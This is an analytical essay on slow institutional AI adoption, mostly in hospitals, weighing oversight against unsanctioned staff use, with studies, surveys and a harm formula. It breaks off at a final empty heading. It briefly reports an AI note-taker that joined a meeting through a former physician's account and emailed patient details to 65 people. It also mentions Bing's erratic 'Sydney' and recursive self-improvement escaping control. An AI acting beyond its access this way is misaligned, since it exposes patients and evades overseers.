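# Slow institutional adoption of AI: time for oversight or a cause of unsanctioned use

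## Institutional delay, individual access and oversight

Hospitals, law firms, utilities and public agencies usually take years to adopt new software because they have to test it, buy it, connect it to older systems, write rules for it and train staff. Until recently, the staff had to wait too. Now a doctor or clerk can use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a phone, often for free and long before their employer has decided whether to adopt one. Some people think the employer's delay protects patients, clients and the public because it leaves time to build oversight. Others think it endangers them because staff use the systems anyway, without oversight.

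OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions by retrieving and summarizing medical research. Its makers offered it free and directly to doctors, bypassing the usual hospital procurement, according to STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. 'We're not crazy monsters'*. At Monument Health, a health care organization in South Dakota and Wyoming, one physician used it with information from more than 100 patient records before the organization found out. Monument blocked the tool, and its chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

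Blocking AI tools on a hospital's network controls only what runs on that network. Doctors may stop using the tools, or they may ask the same questions on their own phones, where the hospital is unlikely to discover that they have shared records, whether one or a hundred.

### Four dates

Arguments about slow adoption tend to run four dates together:

- the capability date, when a system can do the task;
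- the access date, when an individual can reach the system;
- the approval date, when the institution permits its use;
- the reorganization date, when the institution has rebuilt its routine around it.

American clinicians had individual access to OpenEvidence by January 2024, the first month of a JAMA study that counted 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians up to June 2026, as ICT&health reported. Clinicians at the University of Texas Medical Branch have been able to open the tool from inside the electronic health record, with their ordinary work login, only since March 2026 (UTMB, 2026). Institutional access therefore came at least two years after individual access, even though the hospital had agreed to adopt the tool. Price explains less and less of this gap. In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering hospitals free deployment across their whole systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence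 rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Adding the tool to the record is also only the beginning of reorganization, because the hospital still has to decide who checks the answers, what goes into the chart, and what a trainee does when the chatbot and the senior doctor disagree.

Absorption lag is the time between the first good demonstration that a system does a task better than present practice and the institution's routine, authorized use of it. It runs from the capability date, or strictly from that demonstration, to the reorganization date. Approving a tool does not end the lag if hardly anyone in the hospital uses it. The period when every use is unapproved is a separate interval, which runs from access to approval. A hospital can shorten that interval by approving a tool quickly and still take years to reorganize.

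Slow invention differs from absorption lag because it delays the capability itself, which hospitals can do little about. Slow regulation is harder to separate from absorption lag, and the distinction works out differently in the United States and Europe. In the United States, software for physicians that counts as "clinical decision support" usually escapes review by the Food and Drug Administration. According to the magazine article *AI Is Taking over Hospitals*, such software generally must rely on existing medical literature, not analyze scans, explain its reasoning and leave the diagnosis to the physician. If an American hospital takes two years to adopt such a tool, most of the delay comes from the hospital rather than the regulator.

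In the European Union, the law accounts for more of the delay. AI tools for clinical purposes must pass a conformity assessment under the Medical Device Regulation, which ChatGPT has not done (Petersson and Holmén, 2026, *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*). The researcher Júlia Keserű led an inquiry, published in November 2026, with more than 50 interviews of European hospital staff, academics and patient advocates. According to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), managers found the overlapping rules contradictory and nearly impossible to satisfy in full, and European startups with EU funding struggled to get into public hospitals. Meanwhile, doctors under pressure typed patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini. The interviews cannot show how much of the delay comes from the rules and how much from hospitals' cautious reading of them.

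### Unsanctioned use, and what oversight consists of

Unsanctioned use, often called shadow AI, is the use of AI for work without the employer's approval, whether the employer forbids it, tolerates it or has never considered it. Nearly a fifth of the hospital professionals in a Wolters Kluwer survey (2026) admitted to it. The term covers both minor and serious uses. The Swedish physicians whose answers Petersson and Holmén analyzed used unauthorized tools for paperwork and patient letters, but also for second opinions on rare cases.

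Using a forbidden chatbot is clearly unsanctioned, but use that a manager knows about is harder to classify. If a department head sees colleagues drafting discharge letters with ChatGPT and says nothing, the head is tolerating the use. It remains unsanctioned unless the head has the authority to approve it and does.

Unsanctioned use of AI can occur without anyone at a hospital choosing it. A vendor may switch on an AI feature in software that the hospital approved years ago. Because the hospital never considered the feature, its use is unsanctioned even though no employee broke a rule. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. An AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists through the personal calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven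 patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

Employees may also use an approved tool for an unapproved purpose. Sanctioned use requires approval of both the tool and the purpose, and the purpose of a general chatbot is hard to define. Northwell Health, the largest health care provider in New York State, encourages its more than 85,000 employees to use a chatbot called AI Hub and has suggested that it can be used for diagnosis, according to 404 Media's *Leaked Training Shows How Doctors in New York's Biggest Hospital System*. If a suggestion in a training session counts as approval, a doctor who asks AI Hub for a diagnosis is following the rules, but the same question would be unsanctioned at a hospital that had approved the tool only for letters.

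These distinctions matter because they affect which parts of oversight an institution loses: its ability to see what its people do with AI, check it, assign responsibility for it and stop it. Monument could not see what its people were doing until it found the hundred records. ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, ranked AI chatbots as its top hazard for 2026 because people were using them without checking the output enough, 24x7 reported. On responsibility, WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) drew on answers from 50 of the region's 53 member states and warned that AI was spreading through health care without basic legal safety nets for patients and staff. Monument did stop the use, at least on its own network.

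| Example | Visibility | Checking | Responsibility | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden chatbot on a personal phone | Lost | Lost, apart from the user's own | Hard to establish without a record | Lost beyond the hospital's own devices |
| Tool the manager knows about | The manager has it, the institution does not | Informal at best | Blurred between user and manager | Kept, but nobody uses it |
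| Feature a vendor switches on | Lost until someone notices | Lost, since the hospital tested the software without it | Blurred between vendor and hospital | Kept if the settings or the contract allow it |
| Approved tool, unapproved purpose | Kept for the tool, often lost for the purpose | Lost for the new purpose | Blurred between user and hospital | Kept |

Institutional approval does not guarantee that an AI tool has been tested in a trial or that the physicians it affects know about it. According to SAN's *Move fast and heal things?*, many AI tools reach American clinics without a trial that shows accuracy or benefit. *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals* reports that Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, was surprised to find that his hospital had AI drafting messages to patients on his behalf. A spokesperson said that using the tools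 is voluntary, that training is provided and that a physician must approve any output.

### What "superior" can mean

Absorption lag is measured from when someone shows that a system is better than present practice, so its length depends on what "better" means. It could mean that the system scores higher on the task, that the people who use it make better decisions, or that patients end up healthier. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and most of the existing evidence is about scores.

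The best-known recent example is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency room at Beth Israel Deaconess.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues drew these patients at random from people who came to the emergency room during a two-week period and were then admitted to the hospital, according to their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They took each record at three moments: triage, when a nurse judges how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency physician's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each moment, o1, another OpenAI model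 (GPT-4o) and two specialists in internal medicine got the same text and produced up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists graded the lists without knowing which came from a machine. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

The share of lists with the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, came out as follows.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
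|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's score at triage amounts to 51 of 76 patients, against 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, and all the statistically significant differences were at the two earlier moments. Two doctors are also a small sample of the profession. Still, the design is good. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter by allenlimd, disputes how to read the model's 55-point lead on a set of written cases, but even it calls the emergency experiment well engineered.

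The experiment is much weaker evidence about what would happen to patients. As Smithsonian magazine noted, nobody's treatment changed. A better list of diagnoses helps only if it leads a doctor to do something differently, early enough to matter. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and concede that emergency decisions often depend more on triage, where to send the patient and what to do immediately than on diagnostic accuracy. The better doctor went from 42 correct lists at triage to 60 at admission, so part of the model's early lead probably concerned diagnoses that doctors reach some hours later anyway. Those hours can decide the outcome in sepsis, but they do not in many other conditions.

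The scoring also gave credit for including the right diagnosis in a list without penalising wrong ones, any of which might lead to a needless test. The sample included no one the hospital had sent home, so the experiment cannot show how often the model would have raised a false alarm about a healthy person.

The records were also text only, so the model had no direct view of signs such as a patient struggling for breath. Clinicians wrote much of that text, including the nurse's triage note and, later, the emergency physician's account of the examination and reasoning. The comparison therefore did not test the clinical work needed to produce those notes.

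A hospital would give the model to its doctors rather than run it alone, and doctors do not always make good use of good advice. Brodeur and colleagues reproduce results from earlier trials with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult it had a median of 76%, barely above the 74% for doctors with conventional resources. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, called o1 "possibly ready for prime time" and said the open question was how to bring it into clinical work in a way that improves care.

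Results for one model do not carry over to another product, either. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that researchers at NYU Langone Health tested general models against specialist clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, on three sets of clinical questions, and the specialist tools did worse. The JAMA count of OpenEvidence queries did not establish whether the answers were accurate or whether patients benefited. On a strict reading, then, it is not clear that absorption lag has started for the tool that Monument blocked.

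OpenAI released o1, the model tested in the *Science* paper, on December 5, 2024, almost seventeen months before the paper appeared. By then, according to the paper, newer models had supplanted it. Smithsonian magazine reported that Thomas Buckley, one of the lead authors, compared o1 to "ancient history". The researchers expect newer models to do at least as well, which is reasonable. But a hospital that waits for published studies will keep judging models that its doctors have already replaced with newer ones that nobody has yet tested in the same way.

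### Where the views part

People who defend delay can argue that a tool that produces a better list of diagnoses may not make patients healthier. A hospital needs time to find out whether the tool helps in its own wards, to train people, and to settle who is responsible for mistakes. Their opponents argue that doctors already have the tool on their phones, so the hospital is only choosing whether to know about it. Others object that waiting itself leads to late or missed diagnoses. The chief executive of one medical AI startup thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to get second opinions from the most advanced models already, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The executive has a commercial interest in that opinion, though this does not make it wrong. One can also believe that waiting leads to deaths and still doubt that it causes doctors to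 use AI on their own phones.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Hospitals left the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s unused even where they outperformed doctors, and it matters whether the hospitals' reasons were good and still apply. Liability and licensing may restrain institutions more than individuals, which would widen the gap between what individuals can access and what institutions approve. Delay may not cause unsanctioned use at all, since staff might keep using their own chatbots after the hospital provides one. The harm from such use could be small, or large and unrecorded, and it could change as AI systems begin to act on users' behalf as well as answer their questions. The case for waiting also depends on whether institutions use the time for oversight.

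## The case that slow adoption protects

The fullest version of the case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan published in April 2025. They put AI on the scale of electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society. By "normal" they mean that AI, too, will change society only as fast as people and organizations change, and that people can steer it in the meantime.

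The essay is mostly a forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan advise businesses to adopt AI cautiously and to run careful experiments first, but they do not recommend delay for its own sake. In slides with the same title as the essay, prepared for a World Bank conference, Narayanan urged governments to promote the spread of AI and warned them against both hasty adoption and "runaway bureaucracy". Still, the forecast supports a defence of delay. If AI causes harm mainly when people use it, an organization that adopts it slowly has a chance to prevent that harm.

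### Four stages

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers first develop methods, such as large language models, and companies then turn them into applications. In the third stage, early adoption, individuals and firms begin to use the applications. In the fourth, adaptation, organizations, laws and habits change to fit. In the slides, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and something that slows it down.

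| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of whether the product helps people work | Doing a task reliably is harder than doing it once |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | "Extreme personalization" | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

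Absorption lag falls mostly in the last two rows, and surveys can overstate progress there. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Such light use is a good reason to expect slow economic effects but a weaker reason to expect little harm, since a doctor needs only a minute to act on a wrong answer.

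They take their precedent for adaptation, the electrification of factories, from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. This required new buildings, new ways of controlling the work, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training, and owners had to experiment to find out what worked.

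Electrification is good evidence that adoption can take decades even when nobody forbids it, but not that the delay protected anyone. David was explaining why productivity rose so late, and in his account the delay is only a drawback.

The better precedents for slow adoption as a protection are in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, which is where Kapoor and Narayanan expect adoption to be slowest. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They argue that safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing all the conditions in which it will be used. Regulation often enforces this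 caution, for example through the FDA's supervision of medical devices.

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on roads where mistakes could hurt people, so developers could expand testing only a little with each round. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harmed no one.

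An organization has to build or install all of these systems before anyone can use them. A doctor can open a general chatbot without waiting for that, so the decades of lag do not automatically apply to chatbots.

### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine also has a well-known case of a tool being adopted faster than it was evaluated. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, offered hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the risk was high. The model looked accurate in internal tests, and hundreds of American hospitals used it.

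*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

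Kapoor and Narayanan blame one of the model's inputs, which recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Doctors who prescribe them already suspect sepsis, so in testing the model was credited with predicting what those doctors had worked out themselves. On the ward, an alert is useful only before the doctor acts, when the model has no prescription to go on. Epic released an overhauled version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

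The case supports delaying a model's alerts until the model has been tested on past records. The Michigan researchers used such records, and a large hospital could have run a similar check before it let the model alert anyone. But the case also counts against the forecast that medicine will be slow to adopt AI. Hospitals switched on a model that outsiders had hardly tested, which was easy because it came from the company that already supplied their records software.

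### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for delay has four premises:

1. Most harm from AI arises when somebody deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Institutions control deployment.
3. If institutions deploy slowly, errors come to light while few people are exposed to them.
4. Institutions use the time to build safeguards.

If all four are true, slow adoption reduces harm. They are not equally secure.

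An AI system's mistakes seem to cause harm only once it is deployed. A model that misses two thirds of sepsis cases hurts nobody until a hospital relies on it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) describes a long causal chain between a new capability and its effects on society, which gives people many points to intervene. People can also learn from accidents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

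In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital that has never adopted AI can still lose its records to a criminal who uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI would change the labour market slowly but was much more worried about its risks. Thompson's views are consistent, because slow adoption can protect patients from bad software without protecting anyone from hackers.

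Kapoor and Narayanan make their best case for control of deployment with medicine. In the guide they argue that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to ChatGPT. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Since use of the chatbot OpenEvidence spread among doctors, those figures have been a poor measure of how many consult chatbots at all, though many of the questions they ask it will not be requests for a second opinion.

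Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the same guide that AI adoption feels dramatically faster, although they conclude that it is probably only slightly faster. People who got the internet in the 1990s usually had to wait until they could afford a computer, and this delay gave them a buffer in which they practised at work or at a friend's house. With AI, Kapoor and Narayanan write, "that buffer has been swept away", because a new capability can reach users as soon as a company releases it.

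When staff had to wait for their employer to buy an AI system, the employer controlled deployment without any effort. People who think delay is dangerous base their argument on the loss of this control.

**Errors at small scale.** The benefit of slow adoption comes from a few hospitals going first while the rest watch, because use reveals errors. Microsoft evidently did not expect conversations with its early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", to last more than a handful of turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically when users kept talking. If every hospital waits, nobody finds the equivalent fault in a medical tool.

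Slow adoption does not necessarily reduce the number of people harmed before a problem is noticed. Suppose a tool harms one patient in 1,000, and nobody notices a pattern until ten patients have been harmed. If hospitals pool their reports perfectly, the same number are harmed before then whether five hospitals use the tool or 500. With 500, the ten cases happen sooner.

The difference comes afterwards. Say each hospital uses the tool on 1,000 patients a month, and it takes six months to confirm the fault and switch the tool off. Five hospitals harm another 30 patients in that time. Five hundred hospitals harm another 3,000. In general,

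total harm = D + k × r × L,

where D is the number of harmed patients it takes to notice the fault, k is the number of hospitals using the tool, r is the number of patients harmed per hospital per month, and L is the number of months between noticing and stopping. Slow adoption keeps k small, so it protects most when L is long. In medicine L can be very long. The Michigan data on the sepsis model ended in October 2019, and the study appeared in June 2021.

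But small pilots can miss rare errors. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of showing up in a pilot with 1,000 patients. The pilot would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance. Some of what the first hospital learns also may not help the next one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, and that for complex tasks each organization may have to learn separately.

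The case for delay depends on institutions building safeguards while they wait, and whether they do is an empirical question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice.

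A hospital that waits two years to adopt an AI tool avoids the tool's mistakes and goes without its benefits during that time. The wait makes the tool safer to use afterward only if the hospital spends it checking the tool against its own records, rather than leaving the proposal in a committee's inbox.

### Adaptation buffers

Some people who want to use delay for safety have a different interval in mind. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls it an adaptation buffer and defines it as the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones.

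The buffer exists because training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. According to Toner, something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Suppose a new model could help a novice hack a power grid. At first, only a few companies would have such a model, and they could restrict access to it. Grid operators would know what was coming and have a few years to prepare before anyone could run an equivalent at home.

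Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of a dangerous capability, or researchers can get better at forecasting it, so preparation starts earlier. Preparation might mean helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner does not promise that this will be enough, and writes that if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances."

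Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They described adaptation as a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do, and resilience as a society's capacity to adapt.

These arguments concern a different delay from the one in hospitals. An adaptation buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available, and a hospital that adopts slowly doesn't lengthen it. Absorption lag often continues long after the buffer ends, and a hospital may still be considering a kind of system that its staff, and people who want to steal its data, have had for years.

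Slow adoption may even waste the adaptation buffer, the time before attackers have a new AI capability. Toner suggests using that time to get new capabilities into widely used defensive software. If the buffer lasts two years and a utility takes three to approve the software, the utility is exposed for a year. The exposure may be longer in practice. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and they listed hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems with weak defences. The adaptation buffer argument is therefore a reason to adopt defensive tools faster.

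### The backlog

Laboratories keep developing AI at the same pace even when their customers are slow to adopt it. If hospitals take ten years to adopt what laboratories produce in one, unused capability accumulates. A budget crisis or a change of government might then push hospitals into adopting much of it at once, with less preparation than if they had adopted it gradually.

Kapoor and Narayanan use similar reasoning against a different policy. They think relying on restricted access to advanced AI leaves society unprepared for when the restrictions fail, and that "the damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". The same objection could also apply to slow procurement.

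One reply is that the capabilities waiting to be adopted are not yet finished products. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan argues that the pace of adoption limits innovation, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. A laboratory with no hospital customers can train a better model, but it has trouble finding out how the model fails on a ward. Hospitals also need time to reorganize around improved software. This reply is only partly convincing, because a hospital can switch software on without reorganizing anything, as many did with the sepsis model, and a hospital under pressure will be tempted to.

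Another reply is that institutions don't need to adapt to software that is already outdated. A hospital that skips five generations of a chatbot and adopts the sixth avoids the faults of the first five, but its staff also miss the chance to practice. Kapoor and Narayanan's guide describes how early users learned to use the internet safely while it was still slow and had few websites. Hospital staff could learn to supervise AI in the same way, beginning with draft letters, where most mistakes do little harm. If the hospital starts only when AI is ordering tests and adjusting doses, staff will have to learn on those tasks.

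The backlog objection is therefore strongest as a point about experience. It supports starting early on minor tasks, which a hospital can do while still waiting a long time to use AI for dangerous ones.

Faster progress in the laboratories makes the backlog grow faster, and Kapoor and Narayanan have repeatedly had to say whether this changes their view. They mostly think it does not, because they had always predicted slow effects even with rapid advances in capability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) stood by the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs. He gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

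In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its own work, and some people took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan answered with the example of software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck in most work and calls this "a good thing", because it keeps them in control as long as they check the process at enough points. They could lose that control under full recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan suggests regulating directly.

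This exception to the case for delay is bigger than it may look. If AI systems improve themselves inside a laboratory, the process can continue without any hospital, law firm or utility buying anything, so those institutions' caution cannot slow it down or make it safer. Narayanan seems to accept this, since he proposes regulation.

Even among customers, some adopt AI quickly. A US House report of November 2026, covered by The Record, describes companies quickly adopting cheap Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. This may not contradict Kapoor and Narayanan, who predict slow adoption for high-stakes tasks, not for every company. But hospitals adopted the sepsis model even though it was for a high-stakes task.

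Uneven adoption also affects what slower institutions can learn. The first adopters may well be the organizations with the tightest budgets or the least fear of mistakes, and they have little reason to publish what goes wrong. A cautious hospital that waits for others to test a tool relies on them to look for the tool's faults. The sepsis model's faults became public because researchers at one of the hospitals looked for them.

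## The case that slow adoption drives AI use out of sight

Critics of delay think that when a hospital puts off a decision about AI, its staff use AI anyway and the hospital only finds out later.

Their argument has four premises:

1. Staff can reach a capable AI system without their employer.
2. They benefit from using it immediately.
3. While the employer delays, they have no approved way to use it.
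4. The benefit outweighs the risk of getting caught.

If all four are true, staff will use AI in ways that avoid the institution's checks, and they will have a reason not to mention it.

Critics often leave the fourth premise unstated, but it explains why rules alone may achieve little. Suppose a clerk gains g by using a chatbot to write a letter, the employer discovers this with probability p, and discovery costs the clerk s. A purely self-interested clerk uses the chatbot whenever

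g > p × s.

If the time saved on each letter is worth $5 and losing the job would cost $50,000, the clerk will use the chatbot unless the chance of discovery is above one in 10,000 per letter. An employer may be able to monitor its own computers that closely, but not the clerk's phone. It could instead reduce the clerk's gain from using the chatbot by offering an approved tool that does the job nearly as well. Many clerks would obey the rule without calculating this, or would want to protect the people whose details are in the letter.

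Good evidence supports the first premise. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. The software company PagerDuty reported in *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) that 89% of the people who had used AI in their jobs had started using a tool at work after first using it privately.

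The second premise requires only that staff believe AI helps them. Gillespie and colleagues report that 67% of employees in organizations that use AI said it had made work more efficient, though 56% of employees who used it said it had led them to make mistakes. The Law Gazette describes a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to the $50,000 contract analysis tool her organization had installed. Her preference supports the second premise but not the third, since she already had an approved tool.

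The third premise is probably the weakest, at least for big companies. In a Lenovo survey of employees at organizations with at least 1,000 staff, only 22% of those who used AI said their employer provided no AI tools, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The premise fits slower institutions better. In health care, government and transport, 61% to 63% of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that their organization used AI, compared with 90% to 94% in information technology, media and finance. Even an approved tool may not do what employees want, and it may not stop them from using their own.

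On the fourth premise, the Melbourne survey gives a rough idea of how often rules keep people from using AI. Of all employees, 27% never used it at work, and 14% of these (about 4% of all employees) gave as a reason that the tools were not approved or allowed. By contrast, 44% of those who did use AI (about 32% of all employees) had broken their employer's policies or guidelines at least once. This comparison may understate the effect of rules, because only 6% reported an outright ban on generative AI and because it leaves out people who use AI less than they would like because of the rules.

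### Shadow IT

Information systems researchers studied the same behaviour before chatbots became popular, under the name "shadow IT". Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, define it as all hardware, software and other solutions that employees use without the IT department's formal approval. They analyzed a database of such software and found that the most common kinds were utility programs, content applications and "greynets", which are network applications that users install themselves and that evade the network's controls. In reading notes on the paper, the blogger nealtran1905 (2015) writes that people use shadow IT because they want to work and collaborate faster, and that they do not think they are doing anything wrong.

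Ignorance of the rules cannot fully explain unapproved use, because IT staff, who are the most likely to know the rules, were about as likely as other employees to break them in a survey by the research firm Frost & Sullivan and its Stratecast division. The survey covered 300 IT staff and 300 other employees at large companies, Out-Law reported. Of the IT staff, 83% had used at least one online application without approval, compared with 81% of the others.

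Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, explain how restrictions could encourage unapproved use. An employee turns to an unapproved tool because the official software, or the policy on using it, gets in the way of a task. The employer blocks the tool or tightens the policy. The employee now faces a bigger obstacle, and so has a stronger reason to go around the official software and to hide it. Critics of delay have this mechanism in mind, but Haag and Eckhardt presented it as an expectation and called on others to test it.

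Haag and Eckhardt also point out that shadow IT need not start with an obstacle or be secret. Employees may use WhatsApp with their team because their colleagues press them to, and IT managers sometimes know about shadow IT but leave it alone because enforcing the official software would not be worth the effort. Haag and Eckhardt expect people to hide their use when managers enforce the rules consistently. On this view, a hospital that delays approving chatbots is more likely to know roughly how staff use them if it tolerates that use than if it punishes it.

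Kopper, Fuerstenau and colleagues (2018) argue in *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* that a system should not be called "shadow IT" if a department runs it openly and shares responsibility for it with the IT organization. This distinction is useful for AI too, because a survey that counts every unapproved chatbot will include some that a manager knows about and supervises.

Critics of delay most often cite the finding that managers underestimate shadow IT. Haag and Eckhardt write that there is an estimated ten times as much of it as chief information officers suspect. The news article they cite, reprinted as TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), puts the figure at 15 to 22 times and attributes it to Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Cisco examined traffic on large corporate customers' networks from January 2013 to July 2015. According to Cisco's *Shadow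 IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while Cisco counted 730.

Traffic is better evidence than people's memories, and a gap that large is unlikely to be all error. But Cisco counted services without measuring how much people used them. A file-conversion website that one person visited once could count as much as a system that the whole sales department depends on. CIO Dive reported a later count in which Cisco found about 1,120 services where officers had estimated 91, which would mean that they had overlooked 92%. Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester Research, put shadow IT closer to 30% to 40%. Cisco also had a service to sell, launched in *'You Can’t Manage What You Can’t See'* (2016), for discovering and monitoring the cloud applications that a customer's staff use.

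Managers probably underestimate how much unapproved software their employees use, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that they do so by a factor of ten. The underestimate could easily be larger for AI, because Cisco could count only what crossed a company's network, and a chatbot used on an employee's own phone and mobile connection doesn't cross it.

### The compliance university

Employers can also lose influence over AI while writing more rules about it. Aghnia, in *Tempo conflict at the heart of AI in higher education*, describes one version of this, the "compliance university", which responds to AI with more policy, guidance and attempts to detect AI-written work. This activity is reassuring, but the university becomes a "regulatory shell around an informal reality" as students and staff carry on using AI elsewhere.

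In Aghnia's account, a university that adopts AI too slowly still awards degrees but no longer decides how people work. Teaching teams improvise, and students develop their own norms. Similarly, a hospital could have a long AI policy that doesn't affect when doctors consult a chatbot or how they check its answers. The hospital would no longer know what staff were doing, and it would have lost its influence on habits that are hard to change later.

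Aghnia does not conclude that universities should hurry. They are slow partly because fair procedures and consistent standards take time, and a university that adopted AI as fast as vendors move could let its AI tools determine its academic standards. Aghnia presents these futures as possible outcomes of the tension, not predictions. Aghnia cofounded the London School of Innovation, a college designed around AI from the start, and compares it favourably with older universities in the essay.

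The survey by Gillespie and colleagues supports the "informal reality" more than the "regulatory shell". Of nearly 2,500 students, most of them in higher education, 83% used AI regularly in their studies, and 59% of those who used it had broken their institution's rules or guidance. Fewer than a third said their institution had a policy on generative AI use, and about a fifth reported a ban. Large companies fit Aghnia's description better. In PagerDuty's survey, 86% of office workers believed their company had AI policies, and 81% thought it had different rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently.

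### What the surveys measured

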